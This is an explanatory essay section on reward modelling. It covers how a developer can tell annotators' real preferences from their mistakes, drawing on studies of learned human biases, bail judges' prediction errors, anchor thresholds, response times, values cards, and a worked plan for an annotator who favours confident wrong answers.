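### Learning about errors where the goal is known

A developer can study how people make mistakes by watching them on tasks where their goal is known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people on a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby rewards, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged their chance of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose with random noise.

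For each type, a neural network trained on 7,000 examples in which the researchers supplied the rewards, and so learned how that type turned rewards into actions. It then worked backwards from behaviour to unknown rewards in 1,000 further examples. The researchers measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward:

| How the program modelled the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
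|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

All three used the same kind of network, which can only plan approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning people's errors. Their averages favor learning more than that conclusion suggests, since the exact program recovered only 71.9% across all the types.

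A developer can give annotators a roughly known reward by paying a bonus for each correct pick on questions with settled answers. If confident phrasing still adds 1.5 to the log-odds that annotators pick an answer, they are probably making a mistake, because the bonus doesn't reward confidence. Suppose confident answers also win 82% of otherwise even comparisons on unsettled questions. That is again log-odds of about 1.5, so the same mistake would account for the whole apparent preference for confidence.

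This calculation assumes that annotators make the same errors on both kinds of question. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The bonus can also make annotators more careful, and then the developer will underestimate the errors in labels that earn no bonus.

### Comparing choices with outcomes

Records of what happened after a decision can also expose mistakes. Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting whether they will appear in court. A judge who releases many people who then fail to appear may predict poorly, or may think detention is harmful enough to justify the risk. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when the records can be used to distinguish these explanations.

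In his model, a judge releases a defendant if the risk seems lower than some threshold, which depends on how the judge weighs detention against a missed court date. The judge may also learn things in the courtroom that nobody writes down. If the judge predicts accurately, then whatever they learn, the average risk of the people they release can't be above the threshold, and the average risk of those they detain can't be below it. So among defendants to whom the same threshold applies, the people released from one group should never be riskier on average than the people detained from another.

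Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done, but a more lenient judge's decisions can limit the possibilities. For example, a strict judge might release 60 of every 100 defendants who have never missed a court date, and 4 of the 60 fail to appear. A lenient judge, who hears similar cases assigned at random, releases 90 of every 100, and 9 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, the total would be 19 in 100. So at most 15 of the strict judge's 40 detained defendants, or 37.5%, would have failed to appear. If the strict judge also releases people who have missed court before, and 45% of them fail to appear, no single risk threshold fits the strict judge's decisions about both groups.

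This conclusion requires that a history of missed dates affects the judge's estimate of the risk, but not the threshold. Rambachan proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every recorded characteristic might affect what the judge wants, and the judge might have useful private information, any pattern of decisions is consistent with the judge making accurate predictions. The same is true if the missing outcomes could take any value.

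Under several versions of these assumptions, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013, responding too little to the difference between predictably low- and high-risk defendants. The true share may be higher, because a judge can make mistakes and still pass the test. An algorithm that replaced these judges only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk did at least as well as the judges, but whether replacing them entirely was an improvement depended on how one weighed detention against missed court dates.

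Developers can apply the same test to annotators who approve or reject computer programs. The test is easier in one respect, because a developer can also run the rejected programs. If 20% of the neat programs that an annotator approves crash, and only 12% of the untidy ones they reject do, the annotator is misjudging the risk of a crash or cares about neatness for its own sake. The developer has to rule out the second explanation by assumption or with another experiment. Outcomes also don't help with answers whose quality nobody can measure later, such as advice on whether to forgive a friend.

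### Adding fixed points and measures of strength

Comparisons don't determine the zero or the scale of a reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how judgements of single answers can set both. As in the bell-curve version of distributional preference learning, each answer's reward has a mean r and a standard deviation s. The method adds two labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂.

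If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of judgements in which the answer clears each bar, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on a standard bell curve, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

For example, set the bars at 0 and 1 and consider two summaries of a news story:

| Summary | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
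| Joking | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Direct comparisons of the plain and joking summaries would split evenly, as they would if everyone thought the two equally good. The extra labels show that most people find the plain summary adequate, while opinions on the joking one are divided.

The bars can also make scores comparable across prompts. If the low bar is "good enough to send to a user", a developer can use that bar to decide which limericks and which advice about burns need a human reviewer.

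The calculation assumes that every annotator puts the bars at the same height, but one annotator's "good enough" may be another's "excellent". It also assumes that opinions follow a bell curve, which would be wrong for an answer that half of annotators love and half hate. Small errors in the percentages matter when opinions are widely spread. If 55% and 45% of judgements put the joking summary above the two bars, instead of 60% and 40%, its estimated standard deviation would double from 2 to 4.

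Fang and colleagues report better predictions and better-trained language models on four datasets where annotators often disagree. The datasets lacked suitable labels, so the researchers created the bars from the scores of other reward models and automated judges. Their experiments therefore show that the extra labels are useful for training, but not where people would place the bars.

A developer can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this takes more effort and that people may not be good at judging the strength of their own preferences. Their method, ResponseRank, can use response times instead, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and fits rewards so that faster decisions tend to have larger reward gaps between the two answers. It compares times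 only within a suitable group, such as one annotator's labels, because a slow reader may take longer than a fast reader whose preference is equally strong.

Response times can reveal preferences between answers that nobody compared. If someone takes 1.2 seconds to pick A over C and 2.3 seconds to pick A over B, the faster choice probably reflects a stronger preference, so they probably prefer B to C.

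In simulations, ResponseRank did as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times confirmed that the improvement came from the information in them. However, the researchers had generated these times with a built-in link to preference strength. Their test on language data used agreement between annotators instead of response times, and agreement can mislead when a minority feels more strongly than the majority. Response speed also cannot reveal an error that the annotator never noticed.

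Records of what annotators read may help more with unnoticed errors. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse movements to track how annotators read a prompt and two answers. The annotators returned to an answer in about half of the trials, most often the one they eventually chose, and rarely returned to the prompt. A developer could use such records to set aside choices by annotators who never reached the sentence containing a mistake. But annotators can read that sentence and still miss the mistake, and tracking makes the labels more expensive and intrusive to collect.

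### Asking again with better information

The evidence above mostly helps explain why an annotator made a choice. To learn whether they would stand by it, a developer can improve the conditions and ask again.

The most useful version gives annotators the facts. Suppose two randomly chosen groups label the same 200 pairs twice, a week apart, and only one group reads a reliable source just before the second round. If the group without the source changes 15% of its picks and the group with it changes 60%, then reading the source raised the rate of changed picks by about 45 percentage points.

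Annotators might also switch because they think the developer wants them to. The developer can check this by giving some of them an equally polished page that contains an error they could spot with a little care. If it changes as many picks as the sound page, the annotators are following whatever they are shown. On contested subjects, there may be no source that everyone accepts. The developer can then present arguments from both sides in random order and see whether the order affects the result.

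At two minutes per pair, reading adds almost seven hours to a set of 200, so a developer would normally do it for a sample rather than a whole dataset.

Giving annotators more time is simpler, but it can't supply facts they don't have. The developer also needs to assign the extra time at random, because people take longer on hard choices. de Langis and colleagues found that long reading times went with lower agreement between annotators, while re-reading went with higher agreement. The difficulty of a pair could affect both how people read it and whether they agree, so these findings don't show that longer reading makes judgements worse or that telling annotators to re-read would improve their judgements.

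Asking for reasons can reveal a misunderstanding quickly, as when an annotator writes that they clicked the answer they wanted to reject. Reasons are less reliable as evidence of why someone chose an answer. People choosing between faces rarely noticed when an experimenter swapped their choice, and Wu reports that people did only somewhat better with their own moral or political attitudes, noticing 33–50% of the changes. In another experiment, people whose political answers had been secretly reversed then changed how they intended to vote.

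Wu suggests asking annotators to write down their criteria before they choose, though the experiments didn't test this. Writing them down first would at least stop annotators from inventing criteria to suit an answer they have already chosen. A developer could then give the criteria to someone else and see how many of the annotator's later choices that person can predict.

### Asking people what they value

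Another approach is to ask about values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. The aim is to describe values more specifically than a word such as "freedom" does, and in less partisan terms than a slogan such as "pro-choice". For someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, wanting a place intimate enough for a real conversation could be one of their values, whereas needing it to be open is merely instrumental.

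Their method starts with a situation, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion. It has three stages:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good response should pay attention to.
2. It turns the interview into a "values card", which lists criteria such as whether the response helps the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.
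3. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The votes form a "moral graph", in which links lead from each value to those that people consider wiser.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

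Cards describing annotators' values can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same choice. Two annotators who both pick a gentle reply might produce different cards, one about sparing the patient fear and the other about leaving the details to a doctor. The cards also describe the situations in which the values apply, so a developer has less reason to extend a preference about one topic to another.

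Approval of the process is weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. A language model conducted the interviews, and people may readily accept a thoughtful description of themselves. Participants said they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them, which could mean the interview uncovered a value or helped create one. A developer could test the cards by asking participants a month later to pick their own from several equally well-written ones, or by checking whether a card predicts its owner's future choices.

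The votes on wisdom are also comparisons, and someone might vote for a card because it expresses a better value, is better written, or sounds more respectable. Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a language model on the graph to future work, so the trial doesn't show how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

### Whether reflective answers are just more behaviour

A sceptic can object that informed choices, written reasons and votes for wiser values are all more behaviour, so any values could still explain them if paired with the right planner.

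The objection is correct, and collecting more kinds of data will not answer it. But a developer can state the assumption that justifies giving the new data more weight than the old. For the questions about capitals, the assumption might be that annotators who have read a reliable source and have no reason to please anyone usually pick the answer they want.

Even a weak assumption can make a large difference. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the network had to learn how people planned and what they wanted at the same time, with no tasks whose rewards were known. Starting from scratch, it recovered 2.6% of the available reward. When the researchers first trained it to imitate perfect planners and then let it adjust, it recovered 86.4%. It learned from the same behaviour both times. The only addition was an initial assumption that people are fairly competent, which was roughly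 true of the simulated people.

Stating such an assumption lets others argue about it and test parts of it. If it is true, the source should improve annotators' picks on questions that pay a bonus for accuracy. A misleading page should change their picks less than a sound one. Annotators who see their earlier and later picks side by side, without being told which is which, should usually prefer the later one. A sceptic could explain each of these results without the assumption, but an assumption that failed these tests would be hard to defend.

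Developers can also report how much their conclusions depend on the assumption. Rambachan recommends repeating his analysis under different assumptions about which characteristics affect a judge's preferences, to see which conclusions change. A developer could similarly infer the rewards once from the original picks and once from the informed ones. Where the results agree, the conclusions don't depend on which picks deserve more weight.

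This answer is weaker when there is no fact to learn. Some people will think that annotators judge a reply to a frightened patient best when they are calm themselves, and others will think that calm annotators easily forget what fear is like. An experiment can show whether annotators pick differently when calm and when afraid, but choosing which state to rely on is a moral judgement that the developer has to make and defend.

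### A plan for the 70% example

The annotator who picks confident wrong answers over plain correct ones 70% of the time may like confidence, may not know the facts, or may have misunderstood the form. A few hundred further labels could separate these explanations reasonably well:

| What to collect | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs with answers that everyone knows, such as how many days there are in a week | The annotator keeps picking the wrong one | They have misread the form |
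| 100 of the original pairs again, in reverse order | About 58% of the picks match | They have a mild preference with random variation |
| | Nearly all match | They have a stable taste or fixed beliefs |
| | They keep clicking the same side | They are choosing by position |
| 400 new pairs, with a source for a random half | The rate stays near 70% with the source | They care more about confidence than correctness |
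| | The rate falls close to zero with the source | They want correct answers and didn't know them |

The easy questions should come first, because if an annotator misread the form, every other result would mean the opposite. For the pairs with a source, a short question about the fact will show whether the annotator took it in. With 200 pairs in each half, a fall from 70% to 55% would be about three times the typical sampling error, so chance alone probably wouldn't explain it.

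The result may well fall between the extremes. Say the informed annotator picks the confident wrong answer 40% of the time. If confidence adds c to an answer's reward and correctness adds k, then c − k is about −0.41. The developer can separate c and k by also showing the informed annotator pairs in which both answers are correct but only one is confident. If the annotator picks the confident one 80% of the time, c is about 1.39 and k is about 1.79. The annotator likes confidence but likes correctness more, and favored the confident error in the original labels because they often couldn't tell which answer was correct.

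These numbers also imply that a confident correct answer should beat a plain wrong one about 96% of the time, because c + k is 3.18. If it wins only 80% of the time, the effects of the two features don't simply add up, and the developer shouldn't rely on the estimates of c and k.

The remaining question is whether the annotator endorses their liking for confidence. The developer can show them some of their own picks and ask which answer they would want from a chatbot if they didn't know the facts and couldn't check. They may say they enjoy an assured tone and see no harm in it. Or they may say the tone misled them about Sydney, and that they would rather a chatbot sounded sure only when it had good grounds. The second answer would give the developer a reason to keep k in the reward and leave c out.
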